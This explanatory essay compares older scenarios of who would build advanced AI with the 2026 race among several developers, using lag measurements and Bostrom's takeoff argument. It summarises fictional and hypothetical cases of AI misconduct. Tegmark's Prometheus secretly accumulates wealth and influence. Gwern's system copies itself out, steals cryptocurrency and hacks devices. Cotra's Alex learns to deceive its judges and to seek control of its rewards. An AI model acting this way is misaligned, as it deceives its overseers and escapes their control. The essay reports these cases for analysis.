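# Who Would Build Advanced AI: Older Scenarios Compared with the Race Between Many Developers

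## What did older scenarios say about who would build advanced AI?

Writers have described machines that outthink people since the 1960s, and some also described who would build them. In the best-known stories from before November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, the builder is usually a single group, either a hidden team inside a firm or a laboratory so far ahead that nobody else matters. Some writers also considered a secret government programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which made the first atomic bombs. In December 2026, by contrast, several American companies compete for the lead, Chinese developers and developers that publish their models are some months behind, and no known government project leads.

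It is harder to say how wrong the older writers were, because only some of them were making predictions. Others picked a single company to make an argument easier to follow, and said so at the time.

### The terms

An AI model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts those numbers using large amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, and it is a rough proxy for cost because operations need chips and electricity. A developer is an organisation that trains its own general-purpose models, so a firm that only rents someone else's model does not count as one. Most leading developers keep their weights private and sell access to their models. Others publish their weights, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run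 these open-weight models.

The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. The public frontier counts only released models, and may be lower because developers can hold back their best models. The lag between two developers is the time between one reaching a level of capability and the other reaching it.

A takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. A fast takeoff lasts hours to weeks, while a slow one lasts years or decades. The word came later, but the idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design a still better machine, which could then do the same. He called this process an "intelligence explosion".

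People define terms like "slow takeoff" differently. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects a slow takeoff, meaning that world output will double over a full four years before it first doubles within a single year. World output currently takes about 25 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would involve economic growth far faster than today's.

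In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. In a single-winner scenario, one project gains this advantage, even if it began with many competitors. In a many-developer scenario, several developers stay too close together for any one to dominate the others.

### Five questions

A picture of who builds advanced AI bundles together several claims that can come apart. Five of them are fairly easy to check:

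1. How many developers are at or near the frontier?
2. How far apart are they, in months of lag?
3. Who owns them: a state, a large company, a start-up, a few friends?
4. How secret are they? Everyone may know that a company trains models and still know very little about how it does so, which is a different thing from a project whose existence nobody suspects.
5. In which countries do they work?

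A writer who expected three rival companies, each years ahead of the next, would have been nearly right about the number of companies but would have greatly overestimated the gaps between them.

All five questions concern the period before takeoff and can now be answered by observation. Nobody can yet check the separate claims about who would be left afterwards. The answers for the two periods may differ. Bostrom, for example, allowed that a race among many developers could still end with one winner if the takeoff finished before the runner-up could catch up.

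Some texts also make forecasts, which are wrong if events go otherwise, while others give illustrations of how a mechanism could work, which can make their point even if every detail turns out to be wrong. Good's statement about timing was a forecast. Boys Who Cried AI's *I. J. Good*, an entry in a list of predictions about superintelligence, quotes his view that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century. None did, but that error has no bearing on who would build one.

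### Twelve texts from before ChatGPT

The twelve texts compared below were chosen because they are detailed and well known among people who write about AI risk, without a systematic search. Most of them either depict a builder of advanced AI or bear on how many builders there would be.

Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) is the oldest of these works. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, followed with *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects an online argument, begun in 2008, between the economist Robin Hanson, who expected something like ordinary competition, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought one project could get far ahead of the others. *Life 3.0* (2017), by the MIT professor Max Tegmark, came after Bostrom's book. It opens with the tale of the Omega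 Team, which Nautilus reprinted as *The Last Invention of Man*.

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that advanced AI would come as many specialised services. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) and the AI researcher Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) both describe people gradually losing control across a whole economy.

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) is an invented history of the following five years. In 2022, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen published a short story, *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. That same year, Cotra invented a company called Magma for *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, and her colleague Holden Karnofsky reused it in *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed, so the table lists them in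 separate rows.

| Text | How many near the front | How far apart | Who owns them | How secret | Which countries | Forecast or illustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Forecast of a date |
| Vinge, 1993 | Many rivals, none named | Not stated | Governments and businesses | Not stated | Several, unnamed | Forecast with dates |
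| Hanson, 2008 | Many | Small, because rivals copy | Firms | Leaky | Not stated | Forecast |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | Several projects at first | One can pull far ahead | Not stated | Rivals unlikely to share | Not stated | Forecast |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Probably several | Months to a few years | Left open | Left open | Left open | Conditional forecast |
| Tegmark, 2017 | One | No rival appears | A team inside a company | Total | Not stated | Illustration |
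| Drexler, 2019 | Many | Not stated | Many providers | Not stated | Not stated | Forecast of AI's form, undated |
| Christiano, 2019 | Many systems, no developer named | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Forecast in outline, undated |
| Critch, 2021 | Many | Small | Companies | Key algorithm published | Not stated | Illustration |
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Four, with others behind | No figure | Mostly companies | Public products | Western countries ahead of China and Russia | Forecast, loosely held |
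| Gwern, 2022 | One company's experiment and a larger state system | The smaller system wins | A company; a national laboratory | Run too small to report; state system hidden | Mainly the United States | Illustration |
| Cotra, 2022 | One, with rivals offstage | Not stated | A company | Closed laboratory until release | Not stated | Illustration |
| Karnofsky, 2022 | One leader, rivals behind | Six months to two years | A company | Selective sharing | Not stated | Illustration |

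Most of the twelve scenarios name no country, and few give a figure for the gap between competitors. A government programme doesn't win in any of them, despite the talk of Manhattan Projects.

### One team, no rivals

Tegmark's story is the fullest account of a single team. The team, called the Omegas, works inside a profitable company whose other employees see them as likeable dreamers. The chief executive handpicked them and warned them that powerful governments would do almost anything to shut the project down or steal its code. Their system, Prometheus, is still worse than people at many things, because the team has focused on making it good at one task, programming AI systems.

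The Omegas switch Prometheus on at nine on a Friday morning. It is slightly worse than they are at building AI systems but vastly faster, and by ten it has finished its first redesign of itself. The fifth version far exceeds all the team's benchmarks by two in the afternoon. By nightfall the Omegas have decided to start making money, first on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay. Each dollar they spend on rented cloud computing brings in more than two. They expand until they make about a million dollars a day, and stop there because earning more would attract attention.

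The team next sells animated films through a media company that claims to buy them from start-ups in faraway towns. After three months the films earn more than $100 million a day. The team builds data centres through shell companies, and within two years it has far better computer hardware than the world has ever seen, which it keeps to itself. It also files patents through front companies and, within a year of the launch, adds news channels around the world. Later it grooms politicians, and eventually a single power runs the planet.

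The Omegas have no competitor in the story. They joined up because they were convinced that somebody less idealistic would otherwise build advanced AI first, yet no rival appears on the launch weekend or in the years that follow. Journalists soon speculate that the media company has strong AI, and any other laboratory would have had good reason to look harder. The plot seems to depend on the lack of a rival, because with a second Prometheus six months behind, the Omegas could hardly have waited until about two years after the launch to begin steering opinion in earnest, winning viewers' trust first. Tegmark didn't claim that events would go this way. He closed by asking readers whether anything remotely like it could happen, and whether they would want it to.

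### A history written forwards

Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, wrote his scenario one year at a time, from 2022 to 2026, taking each year as given when he wrote the next. He complained that most authors instead start from an ending and arrange the story to reach it. Because he started from the world of August 2021, his scenario began with the companies that existed then.

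In his version of 2022, OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have huge models that handle images as well as text. (DeepMind, a London laboratory, already belonged to Google's parent company, so the four developers had three owners. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, is not on the list.) By 2023 the biggest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars each and take a year to train. In 2024 the United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. Chinese and Russian chatbots exist in 2026 but are "generally less advanced". Small firms mostly build on the models of companies like Google because they lack the money and expertise to train their own. In this account, high costs limit the number of developers, but more than one remains.

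The essay is partly a forecast and partly an illustration. Kokotajlo said it was as realistic as he could make it, but he also expected the real world to diverge from it quickly. He later said in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that he had never been confident of every item and that the method had worked better than he expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that American limits on chip exports to China came in late 2022, not in 2024 as he had predicted. The flood of AI propaganda he described also largely failed to arrive. But he named the companies that would be competing and ranked the countries, which was much more specific than most of the other authors were.

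In Kokotajlo's story, several companies compete up to the point where people lose control. He explained in a later note that his unfinished chapter for 2027 had AI systems taking over, with runaway technological change by about 2029. He left the chapter out of the essay because he found takeover difficult and confusing to write about.

### The small experiment and the invented company

Gwern's story has more developers than Tegmark's, but it also ends with a single AI in control. A researcher at MoogleBook, a fictional technology giant, starts an experiment and leaves it running overnight. An international agreement requires developers to report any training run above 50,000 petaflop-days, or roughly 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and this run is below that threshold. The threshold is less than a tenth of what Kokotajlo had estimated for the largest run of 2024. During the night the system by chance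 becomes much more capable, comes to suspect that it is the kind of AI that seizes power in the stories it has read, and copies itself onto an outside computer. It steals cryptocurrency, buys computing power, and then breaks into about a billion devices through a flaw in the Linux operating system.

A national laboratory owns LevAIthan, a system perhaps a hundred times the size of the MoogleBook run. Its builders have tied it to human checks at every step, which makes it safe and slow. LevAIthan works out what is happening, but its managers decide to audit the warning before passing it on, and the escaped system destroys LevAIthan in the meantime. A company, a state project and an international treaty all exist beforehand, but none of them affects who wins. The AI itself wins, with no developer behind it. The MoogleBook run goes unnoticed because nobody happens to be looking, whereas Tegmark's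 team hides its work with great care. Gwern offered the story to stretch the reader's imagination.

Cotra's scenario is simpler. A company called Magma trains one model, Alex, on a wide range of difficult tasks and rewards it according to human judgements of its work. Alex learns that looking good to its judges earns more reward than being straightforwardly honest. Magma then puts hundreds of thousands of copies or more to work on research, people lose track of what the copies are doing, and the copies have a strong incentive to take control of their own rewards. Other developers appear only as a source of pressure. Cotra expected that somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, would race ahead if it could, and that everyone else would feel pushed to get there first.

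She said that the scenario was very unlikely in its exact form and was "not my mainline picture". Her mainline picture had slower progress and more division of labour between different models. She described one company and one model because that made her argument about rewards easier to explain, and she thought the argument would carry over to messier cases. On that reading, the competition between companies in 2026 doesn't refute her argument, because it differs from the scenario on a point she had already called a simplification.

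Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon* (2022) makes slightly stronger assumptions about the same company, Magma. It is an exercise in nearcasting, his word for asking what people should do if transformative AI arrived very soon in a world much like the present one. Magma has more than six months but less than two years before anyone else is likely to deploy a comparable system. Karnofsky discussed only Magma and an imaginary international agency, but said this was for simplicity and that he did not expect only two organisations to matter. His advice depends more on the head start, because Magma uses that time to make its system safe. If the lag were only a few weeks, much of the advice would need rewriting.

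### What a list of famous stories leaves out

The lone builder appears mainly in the stories. All three writers who invented a company put it at the centre of events, and Karnofsky did the same with the one he borrowed. Among those who argued in general terms, only Yudkowsky clearly thought that one project could get far ahead of the rest. Bostrom thought the outcome depended on the speed of takeoff, while Hanson, Drexler and Christiano pictured AI spread among many parties.

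Writers have good practical reasons to focus on a single developer. A story about one company needs one set of characters and one chain of decisions, but with eight companies the author has to work out how each responds to the other seven. Readers also remember a secret team with a plan better than they remember a market. Tegmark's *Life 3.0* shows how this skews a list like the one above. The book contains many hypothetical scenarios, but the Omega tale is its only self-contained short story, according to SuperSummary's study guide, and is the one that has a row in the table.

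The rows are not independent either. Karnofsky took the fictional company Magma from Cotra, so two single-company entries share one choice of setting, and he credited conversations with Christiano and Cotra for much of his thinking. An industry report that simply assumed several suppliers would have been too dull to make the list. A count of these texts therefore overstates how many people before 2022 seriously expected a single winner. The people who did expect one, Yudkowsky above all, had reasons that don't depend on any story, based on how fast a leader could improve and how long its rivals would take to catch up.

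## How many developers are near the front in 2026, and how far apart are they?

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are competing for the lead in December 2026. Since late 2024, when one of them has set a record, another has usually matched it within two weeks to three and a half months. Perhaps ten other developers, mostly Chinese, release models about as good as those the leaders were selling some months earlier. Estimates of how far this group trails the leaders range from about two to nine months, largely because researchers use different tests and counting methods.

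### The field in December 2026

In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) identifies three American firms that exist mainly to build models: OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Four other American technology companies, Google, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia, began in other businesses but have invested in models of their own. Of these seven, Gul thinks only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are really competing for the frontier.

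Test scores point the same way. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines many benchmarks, meaning standard sets of test tasks, into one number for each model. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks trends in AI.) In late October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169, as Mantell and Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026), while Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. A month later Anthropic and OpenAI held the top two places with newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

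China has many more developers. Gul names fifteen and thinks there are dozens. They include the giants Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, but also DeepSeek, which grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and Z.ai, which came out of Tsinghua University. The food-delivery company Meituan joined them in June 2026 with a model trained entirely on Chinese chips. But producing a family of models is much easier than getting near the front. The Chinese models most often compared with the American leaders come from four developers: Moonshot (which makes Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), DeepSeek and Alibaba (Qwen).

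Most of the leading Chinese models are open-weight, and they now dominate that category. *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026) reports that until about a year earlier, the open models people talked about were almost always Meta's Llamas. Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model from 1 December 2026, is an American exception. Mistral, in France, also publishes weights.

All of these owners are companies. OpenAI and Anthropic used venture capital to grow, and Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Google, Meta and Amazon were public corporations long before they released chatbots.

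None of these developers hides that it trains models, but the leaders say little about how. For example, Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations to train, but its records list no training compute for the top American models of the same spring.

### How to compute a lag

To find how far behind a model is, take its score and its release date, and look back for the first leading model that scored at least as well. The number of days between the two releases is the lag. More generally, for any day *t*:

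lag on day *t* = *t* − *s*

where *s* is the first day on which a leading model had reached the best score that the follower has on day *t*.

On 3 December 2026, Raschka (2026) measured how far open-weight models lag in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* He used the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which puts models from different years on one scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days.

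By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared. Kimi's score was still 337 and the matching date was still 1 September, but another 29 days had passed, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag grows by one day each day until the follower releases a better model, and then it drops. Quoting lags only on release days therefore makes followers look closer than they are on an average day.

Amazon's Ergo scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached on 9 June, so it was 175 days behind when its weights came out. The best Chinese open-weight model was thus about three months ahead of the best American one. Among earlier releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at launch, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

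It also matters whether one measures open models' lag backward or forward in time. The essay *How far behind are open models?* gives the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, from September 2024, which DeepSeek-R1 matched 4.3 months later. Looking back from January 2025, open models were 4.3 months behind, but nobody could have known in September how long they would take to catch up. Similarly, the best closed model on 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2, had a score of 368, and nobody knows how long an open-weight model will take to match it.

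### The gaps between the American leaders

The table below lists six record-setting models and the first rival company to match each one. The release dates and scores in the first two rows come from Epoch AI's list of frontier models, and the rest come from its later data.

| Record-setting model | Released | First match by a rival | Released | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 17 December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 31 March 2025 | 104 |
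| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 31 March 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 16 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 28 May 2026 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) | 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 9 June 2026 | 47 |

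The typical gap is about two months, and the longest is under four. Karnofsky's fictional company, Magma, had a head start of at least six months, which is longer than any gap in the table.

Although the days are exact, the scores are uncertain. In the last row, GPT-5.5 Pro has 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 has 161.0, each with a margin of error of several points. In another version of the same index, which ProPakistani reported in June, Claude Fable 5 led by 161 to 160, putting Anthropic at the top for the first time since June 2024. Epoch's figures therefore show the two models as effectively level and leave open whether Anthropic had taken the lead or just fallen short of it.

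Google's position has changed more than the other two developers' positions. Mantell and Stewart put its Gemini 3.8 Flash at 157 in early September 2026 and its Gemini 4 Argon at 166 in October. Epoch AI calculated that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the nine-point gain equals nearly eight months of progress at that rate. Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 42 days before Gemini's public release on 13 October. The lag is only 29 days if measured to 30 September, when selected partners got access to Gemini.

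Meta and xAI were further back in the spring of 2026. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Muse Spark scored 154.6 that April, a level OpenAI had passed 118 days earlier with GPT-5.2 Pro. xAI's Grok 4.3 Beta came out the same month and scored 148.9, which GPT-5 had beaten more than eight months earlier. Both companies have released newer models since.

### How long landmark models stayed ahead

Some models mattered more than others because they introduced a new level or kind of ability. GPT-3 was the first very large language model to attract wide attention, and GPT-4 was the strongest model in the year after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length before answering. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

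| Landmark model | Released | Time until another developer matched it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | At most about 18 months (Google's GLaM) | Training compute only |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | About 12 months (Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus) | ECI |
| o1 (OpenAI) | December 2024 | About 3.5 months (Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro) | ECI |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | April 2026 | At most about 6 months (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra) | ECI for cybersecurity |

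The GPT-3 row has the weakest evidence. ECI data start in January 2023, so GPT-3 and its first rivals have no scores. In December 2021, Google's GLaM used slightly more training compute than GPT-3, but compute measures effort, and Google never released the model.

GPT-4 led for longer than any other model. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted less than a third as long. Open-weight models took even longer to catch up with GPT-4. DeepSeek-V2 roughly matched it after about 14 months. On a separate set of unusual machine-learning tasks, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that Llama-3-405B was the first open-weight model to match GPT-4, also after more than a year.

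Mantell and Stewart give scores on a version of the ECI built from cybersecurity tests. Claude Mythos Preview scored 165, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, scored 162. By October, GPT-6 Astra had scored 171. Another OpenAI model may have reached 165 sooner, so OpenAI took at most six months to match Claude Mythos Preview. A few of these scores are based on only a handful of tests.

The table could be read as showing that the lag is steadily shortening, and *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument. It splits the history of language models into three eras, of early scaling, reasoning and agents, and tests the models of each era on the benchmarks people cared about at the time. For the first era, these were school-level word problems, multiple-choice questions and short programming exercises. In each era, one company jumps ahead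 with a new method, and then the others work out what it did and close the gap. The paper finds that open models took half as long to catch up in each new era as in the one before. However, three eras allow only two such comparisons, and the paper acknowledges that its choice of models and benchmarks was partly subjective.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were on average 3.5 months behind the frontier. The estimate was rough, and its 90% confidence interval ran from 1.1 months to 5.3. Epoch plotted the best score of any model and the best open-weight score over time, then averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines. It counted near-ties as catching up, so DeepSeek-V2, with a score of 125, matched GPT-4, with 126. The gap closed completely at one point, when Llama 3.1 405B drew level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

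Epoch AI next estimated a gap of four months, for 1 January to 28 May 2026. This time, for each day, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date when the leading model was "not significantly better". To test this, Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the scores each time. The open-weight model counted as having caught up with an older leader if it beat that leader in at least 5% of the resamples.

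That rule is lenient, since a model can lose 94 times out of 100 and still pass. When Epoch required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The longer figure fits the difference in points better, because open-weight models were 8 points behind on average, which is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

Epoch interpreted the change from three months to four as a slight widening of the gap. The evidence for this seems thin, because the method changed between the two estimates and four months lies well inside the first estimate's confidence interval.

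Open-weight models do worse in some specialised areas. The best of them on cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scores at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier, according to an October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Its score of 160 falls between those of GPT-5.4, from March, and GPT-5.5, from April. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

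### How far behind are Chinese models?

Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months. For each day, it measured how long it had been since the best American score was at or below the best Chinese score, treating scores within one point as equal. The 14-month gap is the time Chinese developers took to pass GPT-4, which they did in May 2024. When Epoch published this estimate, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Kimi K2.5 did so in January 2026, a little over nine months after o3 came out.

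More recent figures are all over the place:

- In April 2026 Caixin Global (2026) reported that the gap had largely closed, citing Stanford University's annual AI Index.
- Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, put the shortfall in performance at 6% in June, down from 10–15% over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026).
- By October the figure was around 3%, in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).
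- A report from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, as the headline of Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* has it.
- In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months.
- Six days later Raschka had Kimi K3.1 Pro at 93 days.

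The evidence from general tests reasonably suggests that Chinese models trail American ones by three to seven months, with Raschka's figure at the low end and Epoch's long-run average at the high end. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) points out that some of Chinese developers' capabilities come from American models and chips. The lag therefore would not necessarily shrink at the same rate if the Americans slowed down.

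### Why the estimates disagree

A small percentage gap in scores can mean a lag of several months. On 16 June 2026 Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which scored 152.7 on the ECI when the best American model had about 161, a gap of only 5%. But Google had passed 152.7 with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so the lag was seven months. The percentage is small mainly because the scale's zero point is arbitrary and no serious model scores near it.

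Even when lag is measured in months, the same model can get very different results on two indices. *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro had the smallest open-weight lag recorded on Artificial Analysis's main index, at 2.2 months, where it matched Claude Sonnet 4.6. On the ECI it scored 149.7, well below Claude Sonnet 4.6 and just below GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old. The margins of error could explain some of this difference, but probably not all of it.

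Which developer ranks first can depend on which tasks an index includes. When GPT-6 Astra first topped the ECI, it led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall. Lee shows in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it set a record of 170 on mathematics but trailed by 164 to 167 on software engineering. An index with more programming tasks would have put Anthropic first.

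Two rankings also disagreed in November. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra behind Claude Fable 5.2 in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*. Nine days later, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked it first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. Their test has 206 tasks from fields where they expect the best models to be worth paying for, such as chip design, law and quantitative trading.

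The topics that benchmarks test also shift every 12 to 18 months, according to the newsletter Interconnects, and each shift favours whoever trained for the new topic first. SPAR (2026), an AI safety research programme, found that developers' self-reported scores were on average 5 percentage points higher than independent results, and that this excess did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers. Its estimate of the gap between the two countries varied almost fivefold depending on the measure used.

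Finally, old scores change because Epoch recalculates the ECI as new results come in. In 2026 it also changed the statistical method, as *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 166 to 169 between two of Epoch's reports. Three points is about two and a half months of progress, and more than the typical gap between the American leaders.

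All this makes it risky to extend a trend line. In June 2026 Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026), a half-joking company blog post, extrapolated the shrinking open-weight lag to zero around 3 December 2026. On that day Raschka, using a different index, measured a lag of 93 days.

### What a short lag can hide

When progress is fast, a few months make a large difference. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents do real freelance projects at least as well as the professionals who were originally paid to do them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which had tied for first place on the ECI weeks earlier, each scored about 21%.

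So the leader would have properly finished about twice as many of a customer's projects. But the lag may be short. When *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Going from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year means doubling roughly every three months, and at that pace a model with half the leader's score is about three months behind. One of the two weaker models was also Anthropic's own, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra later that month, so the gap between the companies may have been smaller by December.

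Tests with a strict pass mark tend to spread models out in this way. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of tax work, an agent passes only if it meets 95% of the marking criteria, so one that gets most of each job right can still fail nearly every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with a pass rate of 10.8%, compared with 4.8% for GPT-6 Astra, 3.2% for Gemini 4 Argon and 1.2% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

Open-weight models may be further behind on real work than their benchmark scores suggest. Epoch AI's staff gave six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Mantell and Stewart reported that the best closed models did well on coding and data analysis, but that the open-weight ones struggled even when the task was well defined. In a later round with Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, Hong found that no model met Epoch's standard for an employee.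 Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks, so Epoch suspects that their developers tune them more aggressively to public ones.

All of these lags are also measured using publicly released models. If the leading closed developers hold back their best models more than their followers do, whether for safety or commercial reasons, the true lag is longer than the measured one.

Computing power is spread much less evenly than scores are. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) compares one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The Chinese site has about 7% of the American one's capacity. These are single sites, and a developer can train across several, so the comparison doesn't give the ratio between the two countries' total computing power. American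 spending is still growing quickly. The biggest data-centre owners were on course to spend $770 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

The same imbalance appears in individual models. Epoch roughly estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used 5 × 10²⁶ operations of training compute. Less than five months later, DeepSeek-V3.2 came within half a point of Grok 4's ECI score with about 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 1/120 as many. A developer with few chips can evidently train a model that scores nearly as well as an older American one, but it can't run as many copies of that model, or test as many ideas for the next, as a developer with more chips.

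## Why was one project expected to pull far ahead of the rest?

Bostrom (2014) made the best-known argument for a single winner in chapters 4 and 5 of *Superintelligence*. He guessed that the leading project would be a few months to a few years ahead of the next, and thought even a lead of that size could be enough to take control of the world. Whether it was enough would depend on how long the takeoff lasted and how much of the acceleration came near the end.

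### Lead time and takeoff time

If the takeoff lasts days or weeks and the runner-up is months behind, the leading project finishes its takeoff before any other project starts. If it takes decades, several projects go through it at the same time and none gets far enough ahead to dominate. Bostrom thought a takeoff of months or a few years could lead to either outcome.

He then added that two projects can go through a takeoff at the same time and still end up far apart. He compared them to two cyclists climbing a steep hill, one a little behind the other. When the first reaches the top and speeds down the far side, the distance between them grows, even though the second is still the same number of seconds behind. In the same way, a constant lag in months can mean a growing gap in capability.

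Competitors can narrow the leader's advantage by copying its discoveries, but a project that falls too far behind may no longer be able to use them. Bostrom compared this to cycling into a headwind, where the leader shelters only the riders close behind. He also expected an AI system that ran its own development to leak less than a company does, since it would have no disgruntled employees for competitors to hire. But he admitted in an endnote that a thief could carry an early AI system away on a portable drive.

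### Why growth would speed up after the crossover

Bostrom summarised the speed of a takeoff in one equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Nobody has units for either, so the equation is only qualitative, but it shows that progress can accelerate either because more effort goes in or because the problems get easier. Recalcitrance can go up and down. A jigsaw puzzle, for example, is easy at the start, when the corners and edges go in, harder in the middle, and easy again when few pieces remain.

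The effort to improve an AI system comes from the system itself, the project that owns it, and the rest of the world, including chip makers and researchers who publish their work. At first the system contributes almost nothing. The crossover is the point where it contributes more than the other two combined. From then on, every gain in capability adds to the effort that produces the next.

The crossover matters for the competition because much of the outside effort helps every project. In *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on the book, Katja Grace (2014) noted that before the crossover most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast. After the crossover, most of the leader's improvement comes from its own system, which doesn't help its rivals.

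In the simpler of Bostrom's two worked examples, recalcitrance stays constant and all the effort comes from the system. The system's intelligence then grows at a rate proportional to its current level, so it doubles at regular intervals.

In the other, recalcitrance falls in proportion as the system improves. Before the crossover, a constant outside effort *c* makes capability double every 18 months, which Bostrom considered roughly in line with past progress in computing. After the crossover the system adds its own effort, and the equation becomes:

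d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*) × *I*

The next doubling takes 7.5 months. Solving the equation gives about 4.7 months for the one after that and 2.7 months for the third. Capability has grown a thousandfold just under 18 months after the crossover, and at 18 months the formula gives an infinite value. No real system could follow the formula that far, and Bostrom expected physical limits to take effect before then.

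Bostrom gave several reasons why an AI near the human level might be easy to improve. If a single missing insight had been holding back progress, finding it might carry the system far past people in one step. A system that could read as well as a ten-year-old, but thousands of times faster, might get through the Library of Congress in a few weeks. And if the system ran on an ordinary PC, a million dollars would buy thousands of times more computing power. But he also said that nobody knew how hard it would be to improve the software of a human-level AI, and he did not rule out a slow takeoff.

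### How long leaders had stayed ahead before

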